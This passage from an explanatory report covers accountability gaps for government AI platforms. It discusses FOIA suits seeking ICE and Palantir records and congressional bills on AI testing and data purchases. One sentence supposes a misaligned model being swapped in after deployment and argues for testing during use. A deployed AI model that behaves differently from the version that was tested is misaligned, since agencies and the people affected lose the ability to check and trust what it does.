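The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing. That office has no role at ICE, but it is one of the few places in government where people test complex systems independently of those who bought them.

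### Lawsuits for Palantir records

With the official overseers weakened, private groups are using the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the platforms do. On April 21, 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sued DHS, ICE, the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saying all five had failed to produce records about their use of Palantir's tools. The group wants the contracts, senior officials' communications with Palantir, and the policies on sharing sensitive data with the company.

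The separate suit by Just Futures Law seeks more detail on how ICE's systems connect. 404 Media reports that the group is asking for ICE's presentations about these systems and its agreements with other agencies and with DOGE. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, was reportedly building a "master database" to track immigrants.

These cases could provide the notice needed for later lawsuits. A contract might show that ICE must test each new model, and a lawyer could then ask for the results. But the act covers only existing records, so it can't make ICE run a test. Agencies may also withhold trade secrets and law enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people evade the law. The Dutch government gave much the same reason for hiding SyRI's risk model, and the secrecy helped the claimants win, but a judge who accepts that reason in an American records case will let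 the agency withhold the records.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could fill most of these gaps by statute but has filled few so far. The Brennan Center wrote in March 2026 that Congress had done very little about the military's use of AI, and urged it to require testing before and during use wherever a system threatens safety, privacy or civil liberties. Testing during use matters most for misalignment because it would cover a model that replaces the original after deployment. The proposal concerns the Pentagon, so DHS would need a similar requirement.

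The Center also supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024, but it did not become law. The act would mainly limit the data that reaches a platform. Depending on its final wording, it might cut off some of the commercial feeds that ICE uses, along with the outdated addresses in them. It would not prevent a model from misreading a warrant, since the government already has the warrant.

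Urgent measures are most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. If that bill includes the renewal of Section 702, privacy advocates could try to attach conditions, such as defining a search to include the use of filters and AI agents. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
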